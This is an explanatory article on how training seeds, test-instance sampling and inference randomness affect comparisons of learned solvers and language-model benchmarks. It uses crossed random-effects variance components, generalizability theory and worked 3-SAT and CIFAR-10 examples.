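# Training-seed and test-instance variance in comparing learned solvers

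## Learned solvers, random seeds and test instances

A learned solver is a neural network trained to solve instances of a problem class, such as delivery routes, Sudoku grids or logical formulas. It gets its rules from training, whereas experts design most solvers for such problems by hand. It may work alone or inside a conventional search program. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Good Is Neural Combinatorial Optimization?*, distinguish solvers that construct a solution piece by piece, solvers that improve a finished solution through repeated changes, and hybrids that put a network inside a traditional algorithm. For example, to plan a salesman's round trip through a set of cities, a classical greedy rule goes to the nearest unvisited city, whereas a learned constructive solver uses a network to score every candidate city and picks the one with the highest score.

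Researchers compare learned solvers by running them on a batch of problems and counting successes. Training starts from random numbers, so the same training recipe yields a better network on some runs than on others. Researchers usually draw the test problems at random too, and a batch can happen to suit one network. Either source of chance can produce a lead of several points even when the recipes don't differ.

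### 3-SAT and backtracking search

A common test problem is 3-SAT. An instance consists of variables, each true or false, and clauses, each of which joins at most three variables or their negations with "or". A solution sets the variables so that every clause contains at least one true term. Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, give a small case with four clauses:

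- v1 or v2 or v3
- not v1 or not v2
- not v1 or v2 or not v3
- v1 or not v2 or not v3

Backtracking search guesses one variable at a time and withdraws a guess that leads to a contradiction. Here it guesses that v1 is true. The clause "not v1 or not v2" then forces v2 to be false, a deduction that goes by the name of unit propagation. Next the search guesses that v3 is true, and "not v1 or v2 or not v3" fails, since all its terms are now false. The search backtracks, sets v3 to false, and every clause holds. (A thorough propagator would have deduced the value of v3 without guessing. The worked example skips that deduction, which leaves a mistake to undo.)

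An exhaustive search of this kind can determine whether any formula is satisfiable if given unlimited time, so a test needs to limit how long a solver can run. The solve rate is the share of test instances that a solver finishes within that limit. Phua and colleagues count an instance as solved if their solver reaches a satisfying assignment within 4,096 tokens, the units of text that a transformer reads and writes.

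*TurboSAT* (2025) rates end-to-end neural SAT solvers as less efficient and less accurate than the best classical ones. Phua and colleagues use formulas small enough to solve without a neural network, and they found that simple hand-written rules in the same search program solved every test instance. They present their scores as a diagnosis of how transformers learn and do not claim to have a faster solver.

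### Four kinds of seed

A random seed is the number that starts a pseudorandom generator. With the same seed and the same software, the generator produces the same sequence. A test of a learned solver can involve four seeds, though papers often mention "the seed" as if an experiment had only one.

The training seed, or model seed, fixes the random choices inside a training run. *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) lists the starting weights and the shuffling of the data before each pass. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) adds dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. One number normally sets all of these. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) instead used one set of seeds for the weights and another for the data order, and trained a model for every combination. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025)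 later found that the two affected accuracy about equally on unfamiliar kinds of data, though neither affected it on the familiar kind.

Each training run yields one checkpoint, a trained network with its weights frozen. Two runs with the same training seed can still yield different checkpoints, because parallel processors can round numbers differently from run to run. According to *Error bars*, a set of University of Edinburgh course notes, this effect can be as large as that of new starting weights.

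The training-data seed determines which examples the network learns from. Phua and colleagues train on 5,000 records of a classical solver at work, and a different draw of formulas would give different records. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, treats the draw of training data and the randomness inside the learning algorithm as separate sources of variation. They are harder to separate when a program generates new problems during training. Bi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Efficient Constraint Handling in Neural Solvers for Routing Problems*, generate 20,000 instances in each of 5,000 rounds, so a single seed may fix both the weights and the data.

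The instance seed is the number a generator uses to produce the test set. Changing it tests the same checkpoint on new problems of the same kind.

An inference seed fixes the random choices a trained checkpoint makes while solving an instance, and some solvers don't need one. The Attention Model, a transformer for routing problems, samples 1,280 tours per instance and keeps the best, so its answer depends on the seed. POMO, a later solver, builds one greedy tour from every stop and repeats this on eight rotated or mirrored versions of the map. For 100 stops that makes 800 tours, and *Sampling Luck Masquerades as Allocation Gain* (2026) notes that all of them are deterministic.

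The same seed numbers are also used for different purposes. Phua and colleagues train their models with seeds 42, 123, 456, 789 and 2024 and draw their main test set with seed 42, so "seed 42" refers to both a network and a set of formulas.

Confusing one kind of seed with another can change a conclusion. Bi and colleagues built a solver for routing problems with hard constraints, such as visits that must fall within time windows. To check its robustness, they ran it with seeds 2023 to 2027 "during inference" and found very little variation. On 100-stop tours with time windows, one version came within 0.158 percent of the reference tour length on average, with a standard deviation of 0.001 across the five seeds. They concluded that performance is "stable with respect to random initialization". In machine learning, "random initialization" ordinarily means the random starting weights, which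 seeds used only after training cannot test. However, elsewhere in the paper it means a random starting route for an improvement procedure, and on the time-window problem the solver does sample its first route. The conclusion is correct under that reading, but it leaves open how much the score would change if Bi and colleagues trained the solver again.

Voboril and Szeider (2026) did a similar check in *Improving Constraint Models with LLM Agents*. They ran a conventional constraint solver four times on each of 150 test instances, changing only the solver's seed, and called the variation "solver-side noise", which is a clearer label. All four runs agreed exactly on 102 instances. Swapping one run for another changed about 3 percent of the verdicts in their main comparison.

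### The table of outcomes

Leave inference randomness aside, and the raw result of a test is a table. It has a row for each checkpoint, a column for each instance, and a 1 wherever the checkpoint solved the instance. A method is the whole training recipe, as opposed to any one network that it produces. Invented outcomes for two methods, A and B, show the layout:

| Checkpoint | Instance 1 | Instance 2 | Instance 3 | Instance 4 | Instance 5 | Solve rate |
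|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 80% |
| A2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 60% |
| A3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 60% |
| B1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 80% |
| B2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| B3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40% |

Method A averages 67 percent and method B averages 47 percent, but a researcher who trained each method once and happened to get A2 and B1 would report B ahead by 20 points. The scores also depend on the choice of test instances. Every checkpoint solves instance 1 and none solves instance 3, so a test set with more problems like instance 3 would lower all the scores.

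Statisticians call an experiment a crossed design when every checkpoint is tested on every instance. Dietterich describes a version for classifiers, in which each algorithm is trained on several training sets and all the resulting classifiers are tested on one shared test set. A variance components analysis can then separate the effects of algorithm, training set and test example.

Such a table could support any of three claims:

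1. This checkpoint is better on these instances.
2. This checkpoint is better on the problem class.
3. This method is better on the problem class.

Comparing two rows is enough to support a claim about two checkpoints on these instances. If the claim is about a checkpoint's performance on the whole problem class, the columns are a sample of the instances the generator could produce, and the analysis has to include the variation from that sampling. If the claim is about a method, the rows are also a sample, drawn from the checkpoints the training recipe could produce.

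Which claim matters depends on the use. Dietterich contrasts a laboratory instrument that sorts blood cells with a mail program that learns to filter junk. The instrument's maker ships one trained classifier and wants the best one available. The mail program keeps learning on each user's computer, so its maker has to choose a learning algorithm. The same distinction explains why *We need to talk about random seeds* considers it safe to train with several seeds and keep the network that does best on validation data. This is a sensible way to get a good checkpoint, but it gives little information about the training recipe.

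Research papers are mostly about methods, but a significance test between two checkpoints cannot establish that one method is better than another. Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, showed this by comparing a method with itself. For each of seven language-tagging tasks, they trained the same network design 100,000 times, changing only the random numbers. They split the trained models into two groups and compared them in pairs, using a standard test at the 5 percent level. Since both groups came from the same method, a suitable test for comparing methods should have found a difference in at most about 5 percent of pairs. This test found one in 11 to 34 percent, depending on the task. When they kept only the best of every 50 models, by score on separate development data, it still found one in 9 to 29 percent. Reimers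 and Gurevych do not blame the test, which assesses whether one trained network would beat another on the whole data distribution. The mistake is to treat its result as a comparison of methods. The argument applies beyond language processing, to any method whose training depends on random numbers.

### Standard deviation and standard error

Suppose that N checkpoints of one method have solve rates x₁ to x_N, with mean x̄. The standard deviation s measures how far a single checkpoint typically lies from that mean:

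s = √[ Σ(xₙ − x̄)² / (N − 1) ]

The standard error measures how far the mean itself typically lies from the value it would approach with endless checkpoints:

SE = s / √N

Training more checkpoints shrinks the standard error but leaves the standard deviation roughly unchanged. According to the University of Edinburgh notes, the true mean lies within one standard error of the estimate about two-thirds of the time and within two about 95 percent of the time. This holds only when N is large, and five training runs is a small sample.

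The same formulas work along a row of the table. A checkpoint that solves 58 of 200 instances has a solve rate of 29 percent. Its outcomes are all 0 or 1, so their standard deviation is √(0.29 × 0.71), or about 0.45, and the standard error is 0.45/√200, or 3.2 percentage points. This standard error describes how the checkpoint's score might differ on other instances. It doesn't measure how results would vary between training runs.

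In papers on learned solvers, the "plus or minus" after a score is usually a standard deviation over repeated runs. Phua and colleagues vary the training seed between runs, while Bi and colleagues vary the inference seed, so the reader has to check what changed. Some papers print a standard error instead, and according to the Edinburgh notes, the difference is not always clear. Recht (2025), in *Standard error of what now*, quotes the checklist of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, which since 2024 has asked authors to state which of the two they show and which sources of variation it covers.

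### Two transformers on 3-SAT

Phua and colleagues compare two versions of a small transformer with about 6 million parameters. The network picks the next variable and its value, and signals when to backtrack. A surrounding program makes the deductions, detects contradictions and carries out the backtracking. Each step adds a block of text that records the state of the search and the action taken.

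The versions differ only in the attention mask, the rule that sets which tokens each token can draw on. Under a causal mask, a token can draw on everything before it, including all past steps. Selective State Attention (SSA) hides the past steps, so a token in the current block can draw only on the formula, the earlier part of its own block, and a few auxiliary tokens that carry information about the formula. The reasoning is that the right moment to backtrack depends only on the current state of the search, since two paths to the same state leave the same options open.

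Each version has five checkpoints, one per training seed. The main test set contains 200 formulas generated from instance seed 42, each with 50 variables and 200 clauses. The generator picks a random assignment and builds a formula that the assignment satisfies. Every formula therefore has at least one solution, so failing to find one is always the solver's error.

Every checkpoint goes through two test protocols. In the cumulative protocol the history stays: each new block joins a growing text, as in training. In the state-rebuilt protocol the program discards the history at every step and supplies only the formula and the current state. The solve rates, in percent, came out as follows:

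| Mask | History kept | History discarded |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 28.9 ± 1.9 | 93.4 ± 2.3 |
| Causal | 16.5 ± 11.2 | 4.8 ± 1.2 |

SSA does much worse when the history is present, even though it cannot read the history. Phua and colleagues attribute this to position, because as the text grows, the current block sits further along than any block did in training.

The ± is the standard deviation over five checkpoints. SSA leads by 88.6 points when the history is discarded, far more than the spreads in the table could explain. With the history kept, the lead is 12.4 points, and a causal checkpoint one standard deviation above its mean would score 27.7, close to the SSA average. The standard errors of those two means are about 0.8 points for SSA and 5.0 for causal. All four averages use the same 200 formulas, so we can't tell from the ± figures whether seed 42 drew an easy set or a hard one. Phua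 and colleagues therefore also ran the ten checkpoints on formulas from three more instance seeds.

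## How model and instance variance combine in one score

One equation covers both sources of chance in a solve rate, the training runs and the test instances. Statisticians call it the crossed random-effects model, and it splits every entry in the table of outcomes into four parts:

yₛᵢ = μ + aₛ + bᵢ + cₛᵢ

Here yₛᵢ is 1 if checkpoint s solves instance i, and 0 otherwise. The grand mean μ is the solve rate over every checkpoint the recipe could produce and every instance the generator could draw. The checkpoint effect aₛ is that checkpoint's solve rate over all possible instances, minus μ. The instance effect bᵢ is the share of all possible checkpoints that solve that instance, minus μ. The interaction cₛᵢ is what remains of yₛᵢ after subtracting μ, aₛ and bᵢ.

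Suppose μ is 0.20, a checkpoint solves 25 percent of all instances, and 60 percent of checkpoints solve a particular instance. The checkpoint effect is then 0.05 and the instance effect is 0.40. Added to μ, they give 0.65, but the outcome has to be 0 or 1, so the interaction is 0.35 if the checkpoint solves the instance and −0.65 if it fails. Interaction is therefore usually large in a table of zeros and ones, even if no checkpoint is especially good at any kind of instance.

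Each effect has a variance component: V_model for checkpoints, V_instance for instances and V_interaction for the remainder. When each outcome is 0 or 1, the three components add up to μ(1 − μ).

Some solvers also make random choices while solving. *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) applied the crossed model to small networks trained to pick up a red ball in a grid world, with training seeds as the rows and maps as the columns. Those networks sample their actions, so the same network can succeed on a map once and fail the next time. Reveron-Fonseca replayed every trained network three times on every map and added a fifth term for this inference noise to the equation.

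Without repeated observations in each cell, an analysis cannot separate noise from interaction. *DEPART* (2026), an analysis of language models across 54 languages, omits its highest-order interaction because it has only one observation per cell.

### The variance of an average

Let S be the number of checkpoints and N the number of instances. (The standard-error formula given earlier used N for checkpoints.) Averaging the whole table gives

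ȳ = μ + (mean of the S checkpoint effects) + (mean of the N instance effects) + (mean of the SN interactions)

The variance of a mean of uncorrelated quantities is their variance divided by how many there are. A checkpoint effect appears in N cells of the table, but it is the same number in each, so testing on more instances does nothing to average it out. The same holds for an instance effect, which appears once for every checkpoint. Only the interactions take a new value in every cell. Hence

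Var(ȳ) = V_model/S + V_instance/N + V_interaction/(SN)

and the standard error is the square root. Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, gives the same formula for people answering test questions. The derivation requires random sampling of rows and columns, but it does not require bell-shaped distributions, so it holds for zeros and ones.

Extra training runs and extra instances both shrink the interaction term, but only extra runs shrink the model term, and only extra instances shrink the instance term. If solving is random and each checkpoint attempts each instance R times, the formula gains a term V_noise/(SNR), and extra attempts shrink only that term.

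In an invented example, a method solves 20 percent of instances, with V_model = 0.0025, V_instance = 0.0575 and V_interaction = 0.10. These add up to 0.16, the required total of 0.2 × 0.8. The value of V_model means that checkpoints typically differ from the method's average by 5 percentage points. The table gives each term in squared percentage points.

| Checkpoints | Instances | Model term | Instance term | Interaction term | Standard error |
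|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 5.00 | 2.88 | 1.00 | 3.0 points |
| 5 | 2,000 | 5.00 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 2.3 points |
| 20 | 200 | 1.25 | 2.88 | 0.25 | 2.1 points |

Testing on ten times as many instances reduces the standard error from 3.0 points to 2.3, but with only five checkpoints, no number of instances could bring it below 2.2. Adding fifteen training runs instead helps slightly more here, though the error cannot fall below 1.7 points while there are only 200 instances. With other variance components, adding instances could help more than adding runs. The choice also depends on what a training run costs, which the later section on sample sizes covers.

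V_model makes up under 2 percent of the total variance of 0.16 but contributes 56 percent of the squared standard error in the first row because it is divided by a small number.

### What the spread between seeds leaves out

Papers on learned solvers usually compute a standard error from the S solve rates alone. In the example, the solve rates of five checkpoints on the same 200 instances have an expected variance of V_model + V_interaction/N, or 0.0030. This gives a standard deviation of about 5.5 points and a standard error of 5.5/√5, or about 2.45 points.

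The full standard error is 3.0 points, larger than the usual one because it includes the instance term. An easy draw of instances raises all five solve rates together, so the spread between those rates doesn't reflect it. Leaving out the instance term matters more as checkpoints are added. With 100 checkpoints on the same 200 instances, the usual standard error falls to 0.55 points, while the full one is still about 1.8.

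A researcher with one checkpoint tends to understate the method's standard error by leaving out V_model, the variance between training seeds. The standard error computed from the checkpoint's outcomes on 200 test instances is about 2.8 points, but the full standard error, which includes V_model, is 5.7. Testing the checkpoint on 2,000 instances reduces the first figure to 0.9 but the full one only to 5.1.

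Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured the effect of this second mistake in a related setting. Three language models judged 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two other language models' answers. Each judge saw every match under five wordings of the instructions. Messing took the average over all 15 combinations of judge and wording as the correct value, then checked how often a 95 percent interval from a single combination contained it. Coverage was reasonable with 100 matches per sample but dropped to 78 percent with 2,000, because the interval tightened around the average of that one combination. Here, a single judge and wording correspond to a single checkpoint, and the matches correspond to instances.

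### Estimating the components from mean squares

Nobody knows the variance components in advance, but a crossed table contains enough information to estimate them. The standard method uses three mean squares:

- MS_model = N × Σ(row mean − grand mean)² / (S − 1)
- MS_instance = S × Σ(column mean − grand mean)² / (N − 1)
- MS_interaction = Σ(entry − row mean − column mean + grand mean)² / [(S − 1)(N − 1)]

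Row means differ partly because checkpoints differ and partly because a finite number of interactions does not average out to zero. In expectation, MS_model equals V_interaction + N × V_model, and MS_instance equals V_interaction + S × V_instance. MS_interaction has an expected value of V_interaction. Solving for the components gives the estimators in Brennan's report:

- V_interaction ≈ MS_interaction
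- V_model ≈ (MS_model − MS_interaction)/N
- V_instance ≈ (MS_instance − MS_interaction)/S

Method B in the earlier table had three checkpoints, which solved 80, 20 and 40 percent of five instances. Its mean squares are 0.467 for the model, 0.433 for instances and 0.133 for interaction. These give estimates of 0.067 for V_model, 0.10 for V_instance and 0.133 for V_interaction. With these estimates, the variance formula gives a standard error of 23 percentage points on an average of 47 percent, so the fifteen outcomes provide only a rough estimate of the method's solve rate.

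Method A's half of the table gives V_model = −0.017. Although a variance cannot be negative, its estimate comes from a subtraction, which gives a negative result when the rows differ by less than expected from the interaction alone. Reveron-Fonseca reports such estimates as zero. Three training runs are too few to show a modest difference, so this estimate does not establish that all training runs of method A are equally good.

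Real studies can also have too few rows for a precise estimate. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) used this approach to test whether language models keep their relative safety scores when the benchmark or the surrounding software changes. Its main analysis had five models. The result is a coefficient between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the models' relative positions carry over perfectly. Three reasonable variations of the analysis produced 0.58, 0.00 and 0.37, and all three intervals ran from zero to at least 0.75. One variation used restricted maximum likelihood, which can handle a table with missing cells but could not make up for the small number of models.

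### Fixed instances and random instances

The instance term belongs in the standard error only if the test instances are a sample from a larger population. Statisticians call a factor random when its levels are such a sample and fixed when they are not. *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* (2023) describes fixed effects as those a researcher can observe exhaustively.

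The classic warning about confusing the two comes from psychology, where Herbert Clark described the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" in 1973. He used a thought experiment from Edmund Coleman, which *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells. One experimenter believes that some measurement, such as the time people take on a language task, is higher for nouns than for verbs. The experimenter picks nouns and verbs at random, recruits participants, and finds a statistically significant difference in the expected direction. A second experimenter, who believes the opposite, picks other words at random and finds a significant difference the other way. Both results may be correct for the words tested, but neither supports a general claim about nouns and verbs, because neither test accounts for the random choice of words. Recruiting more participants would not fix this, just as training more checkpoints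 does not shrink V_instance/N.

Forster and Dickinson simulated experiments of this kind in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. In extreme cases, the test that averages over words and the test that averages over participants each produced false positives at least ten times as often as intended. Combined tests that allow for both sources of variance avoided this, but they were very conservative when the words varied little, so they could miss real differences.

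Generalizability theory turned the distinction into a method for designing measurements. Lee Cronbach and three colleagues wrote the definitive account in a 1972 book. Users of the theory first run a study to estimate variance components, then use those estimates to work out how precise another design would be. Before the second step, they have to state which conditions they want to generalize over.

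Brennan (1992), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, illustrates the choice between random and fixed prompts with an invented writing exam in which each person answers three essay prompts and two raters mark every essay. The variance between people is 0.25. Another 0.05 comes from people doing better on some prompts than on others, and 0.04 from the remaining interactions. If the prompts are a random sample, the 0.05 counts as error, and the exam's reliability is 0.25/0.34, or 0.74. If the prompts are fixed, doing well on these three is part of what the exam is meant to measure. The 0.05 then counts as signal, and the same marks give a reliability of 0.30/0.34, or 0.88. However, an investigator who treats prompts as fixed cannot draw conclusions about other prompts.

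Brennan's way of deciding is to imagine repeating the measurement and to ask what would stay the same. For five checkpoints on 200 instances, the invented solver example gives four answers:

| Kept the same in a repeat | Terms in the variance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints and instances | None, if solving is deterministic | 0 |
| Checkpoints only | V_instance/N + V_interaction/(SN) | 2.0 points |
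| Instances only | V_model/S + V_interaction/(SN) | 2.45 points |
| Neither | All three | 3.0 points |

The usual standard error over seeds is correct for a claim about how the method performs on these 200 instances, but too small for a claim about the problem class.

Treating a benchmark as fixed is defensible. Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, argued that psychologists had misunderstood Clark's critique. Schuurman (2011) summarizes the objection in seminar slides. Experimenters seldom pick words at random. They match words across conditions or rotate them between conditions, which removes much of the bias that Clark worried about. A similar defence works for benchmarks. People often assemble them by hand, so the problems are not a random sample from any population. Two solvers tested on the same problems are also matched as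 closely as possible, and an easy test set raises both scores. Reveron-Fonseca drops the map term for this reason when comparing two kinds of network on a shared set of maps.

Testing methods on the same instances reduces the effect of instance variance on a comparison more than on a single score. If a paper reports that one method solves 20 percent of formulas with 50 variables, that figure still depends on which formulas were drawn. Even in a comparison, only the instance effects common to both methods cancel. The test set may still contain unusually many instances that suit one of them, as the later section on paired comparisons explains.

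The objection about sampling is also weaker for learned solvers than for word lists. Brennan concedes that random sampling is "seldom if ever literally true" in educational testing and calls it a useful idealization, but it is literally true when a generator draws formulas from an instance seed. Treating those formulas as fixed is hard to defend unless the claim covers only the formulas tested. The choice is less clear for a hand-built benchmark, where an interval that treats the problems as random is valid only if future problems resemble them.

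Many published intervals for language models treat instances as fixed, often without being labelled that way. Messing found that MLE-bench and PaperBench, two benchmarks for AI agents, report a standard error across repeated runs of the same tasks. OpenAI does something similar in its model documentation and warns that the intervals can be too narrow. Messing also recalculated the intervals for Terminal-Bench 2.0, which ranks 17 models on 89 command-line tasks. The published intervals separate 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models, but Messing's overlap for all 16. Messing's are wider because he treats both the tasks and the software that connects a model to the command line as random factors. Overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are equal, especially when both attempted the same tasks.

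Results from rerunning a finished system generalize even less widely. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to grade language learners, points out that agreement between reruns generalizes only to the same prompt and the same model. The same limit applies to the five inference seeds that Bi and colleagues used for their routing solver.

### The same model applied to language models

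Since 2025, several groups have split language-model scores into components of this kind. The rows in their data are usually different models or prompting methods, so the component sizes do not carry over to training seeds. Their results still show how the crossed model behaves on real data and where it fits poorly.

*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) ran every system 30 times on six tasks, from arithmetic puzzles to writing sonnets. It compared ten reasoning strategies on one language model, then twelve language models with one simple strategy. It split the variance in scores into effects of the task, the system, the item and their interactions, plus a repeat effect that raises or lowers the scores of all the items in one run. Repeat effects accounted for 1.2 percent of the variance across strategies and 0.6 percent across models. All the terms together left 24.8 percent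 of the variance unexplained across strategies and 26.7 percent across models.

Potatmitis and colleagues treat the unexplained quarter as their most important finding. Under the crossed model, much of it may be ordinary inference noise, where a system gets an item right in one run and wrong in another. This noise remains after the analysis accounts for how well the system does on each item and how each run went overall. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a language model always choose its most probable next token, did not remove the variation between runs. Potatmitis and colleagues suggest that the providers' hardware and software, along with randomness in the strategies themselves, may be responsible.

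The repeat effect deserves more attention than 1.2 percent suggests. It shifts a whole run, so averaging over items doesn't reduce it, though it does reduce the noise in single items. On a benchmark of 100 items, the unexplained 24.8 percent would shrink to about 0.25 on the same scale, well below 1.2. However, 1.2 may be too high. Potatmitis and colleagues assign variance to one factor after another, which can attribute a little noise to each factor. The mean-square estimators subtract that noise. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) recommends checking for this problem by running the same estimators on data known to contain no such effect.

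In Messing's decompositions, the balance between sources of variance depends heavily on the task. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with an answer key, differences between questions made up about 80 percent of the variance of the average score. On AILuminate, a safety benchmark scored by three language models acting as judges, the choice of judge contributed 44 percent and differences between items within a hazard category 21 percent. These are shares of the variance of an average, after division by the sample sizes, so they are not comparable with the ReasonBENCH figures.

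The simple equation fits several features of the data badly. It has a single V_noise, but on AILuminate the noise between repeated judgements was about 30 times as large for sex crimes as for specialized advice. The number of tokens a system uses differs from run to run and belongs to neither a row nor a column. Potatmitis and colleagues had to add it separately, and it explained 5.7 percent of the variance across strategies.

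Instances can also come in families. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tests models on arithmetic problems made by filling templates with new details. Its statistical model includes a separate effect for the template. Problems from one template tend to be hard or easy together, so a thousand problems from ten templates contain much less information about difficulty than a thousand unrelated ones. The same applies to a solver benchmark whose instances are variations on a few originals.

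*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* also replaces the additive equation with a logistic one, in which effects add on the log-odds scale and the predicted chance of success stays between 0 and 1. The logistic version suits questions about why some instances are harder than others, but the additive version is sufficient for the standard error of a solve rate. When Messing refitted the MMLU data on the logistic scale, the share of variance due to differences between questions within a subject category changed only from 72.2 to 71.4 percent, although the share due to prompt wording rose from 2.7 to 6.1 percent.

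Messing's decision to exclude one of the five MMLU prompts made a much larger difference. That prompt did not ask for a letter as the answer, so many responses were cut off before they gave one. Keeping it and marking the cut-off responses wrong would have raised the share due to prompts to 70 percent.

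## How much a score moves when the model is retrained

The size of V_model, the variance between checkpoints, depends on how much a new training seed changes the solver's performance. A new seed always leads to different weights, but its effect on performance varies widely between systems.

### From a seed to a trained network

Training adjusts a network's weights in many small steps, each of which starts from the weights the previous step left and reduces the error on a small batch of examples. A new seed changes the starting weights or the early batches, so every later step starts from slightly different weights. This hardly matters in a linear model with a standard penalty on large weights, because a single set of weights is best and training always ends near it. But a neural network has many sets of weights that fit the training data about equally well, and tiny early differences determine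 which one training reaches.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, found that a tiny change to one initial weight can make two networks disagree almost as often as different seeds do. Jordan trained pairs of image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Both networks in a pair had identical seeds, but Jordan multiplied one randomly chosen weight in one of them by 1.001 before training. After 128 epochs (passes through the training data), the two networks disagreed on 5.14 percent of test images, compared with 5.19 percent for networks with entirely different seeds. Summers and Dinneen had reached a similar conclusion two years earlier.

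Any small change is enough to make training runs diverge, so the effects of different random choices don't add together. Jordan used separate seeds for the starting weights, the order of the data and the random alterations to the images. In runs of 64 epochs, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.160 percentage points when all three varied and 0.158 when only the starting weights varied. In runs of 4 epochs, where differences have less time to grow, the figures were 0.45 and 0.38. Fixing the data order therefore does almost nothing to make long training runs more repeatable.

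### Does a lucky seed give a better network?

For the main experiment, Jordan trained 60,000 networks for each of 0, 4, 16 and 64 epochs. The 64-epoch networks classified 94.42 percent of the 10,000 test images correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points. The best and worst were 1.4 points apart. Some networks scored above 95 percent, making over 10 percent fewer errors than average.

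To find out whether those seeds had produced better classifiers, Jordan split the test images into two halves of 5,000 and scored every network on both. A better network should do well on both halves. Networks trained for 4 epochs that did well on one half tended to do well on the other, but this correlation almost disappeared among networks trained for 64 epochs. Of these, the top quarter on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points, and the best network on the first half did no better than average on the second. Picking the best of many seeds on one half would have raised the score there without giving a better classifier.

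Errors on single images behaved the same way. After 64 epochs, 36.2 percent of networks got one image right and 60.7 percent got another right. If the two outcomes were independent, 21.97 percent (0.362 × 0.607) would get both right, and 21.83 percent did. Among nearly 50 million pairs of test images, only five departed from independence by more than 2 percentage points.

If a run's failures on different instances are independent, the spread of scores can be calculated from the failure rate on each instance. Let eᵢ be the share of runs that fail instance i. A run's result on that instance has variance eᵢ(1 − eᵢ), and its score is the average of N such results, so the variance of the score is Σ eᵢ(1 − eᵢ)/N². For the 64-epoch networks, this formula gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the observed 0.149. For the 4-epoch networks, it gives 0.22, far below the observed 0.56.

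Any excess over the prediction comes from real differences between networks. Jordan proved that the following is an unbiased estimate of the true variance, meaning the variance between runs in accuracy on the whole population of images:

true variance ≈ N/(N − 1) × [observed variance − Σ eᵢ(1 − eᵢ)/N²]

This true variance is V_model in the crossed model. The observed variance between runs on a shared test set is V_model + V_interaction/N, and the average of eᵢ(1 − eᵢ) is V_model + V_interaction. Dividing that average by N and subtracting it from the observed variance removes the interaction term, but also removes V_model/N. Multiplying the result by N/(N − 1) corrects for this and gives V_model.

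With only a few runs, an analyst has to multiply each eᵢ(1 − eᵢ) by S/(S − 1) first. The formula then exactly matches the mean-square estimator of V_model. For the three checkpoints of method B in the invented table of outcomes, the observed variance is 0.093 and the corrected sum is 0.040, and 5/4 of their difference is 0.067, as before.

For the 64-epoch networks, the estimated true standard deviation is 0.033 points. About 95 percent of the variance in their scores therefore came from the finite test set. Jordan concluded that under such conditions a researcher can train each recipe once with confidence. That holds for accuracy on the population of images, but a single run's score still includes the interaction noise of its test set. Although the networks make about the same number of errors, any two of them disagree on about one image in twenty.

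Jordan also explained why some spread on a finite test set is unavoidable. Trained classifiers tend to be calibrated as a group, so of the images that 30 to 40 percent of networks call cats, 30 to 40 percent really are cats. In a two-class problem, if a share q of networks answers "yes" on a group of instances and "yes" is correct for the same share q of them, a network errs with probability 2q(1 − q), and the variance of its outcome is half that, q(1 − q). If the runs don't truly differ, the variance of a score on N test instances is therefore about the error rate divided by 2N, which a researcher can estimate from one run. Across 511 two-class tasks built from CIFAR-10, this estimate matched the observed spread almost perfectly. It could also work for a network that classifies formulas as satisfiable or unsatisfiable, but not for a solver that has to produce a solution, because the argument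 depends on there being two possible answers.

### Unstable training and unfamiliar test data

Jordan found two exceptions to the rule that all seeds are about equally good. One is unstable training. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. Scores for the larger model varied far more, and nearly all of its variation was real:

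| Networks | Observed standard deviation | Estimated true standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4 epochs | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10, 64 epochs | 0.149 | 0.033 |
| ImageNet | 0.118 | 0.034 |
| BERT, smaller model | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| BERT, larger model | 2.24 | 2.08 |

The difference matters to anyone who trains several checkpoints and keeps the one that does best on validation data. With the smaller BERT, seeds in the top 15 percent on validation data scored only 0.09 points above the average on the test set. With the larger one, choosing a checkpoint this way can yield a better network.

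The observed spread can be a poor guide to the true spread. When Jordan doubled the learning rate (the size of the training steps) from its best value on CIFAR-10, the observed standard deviation rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, while the estimated true variance rose fivefold.

The other exception is distribution shift. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and tested them on several further sets. The true standard deviation was 0.071 points on a newer set meant to resemble the original. On a set of sketches it was 0.257, large enough that 50 training runs would usually include two networks more than a point apart. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* found the same pattern. In Jordan's experiment, a network's accuracy on sketches was unrelated to its accuracy on another shifted set, made up of photographs of objects.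 Jordan could not explain why networks differ more on shifted data.

The language-tagging networks that Reimers and Gurevych trained probably also differed in real quality, because significance tests between them showed differences far more often than they would for equally good checkpoints. Jordan's small figures are for well-trained image classifiers from 2023, so the variation in a learned solver's score has to be measured separately.

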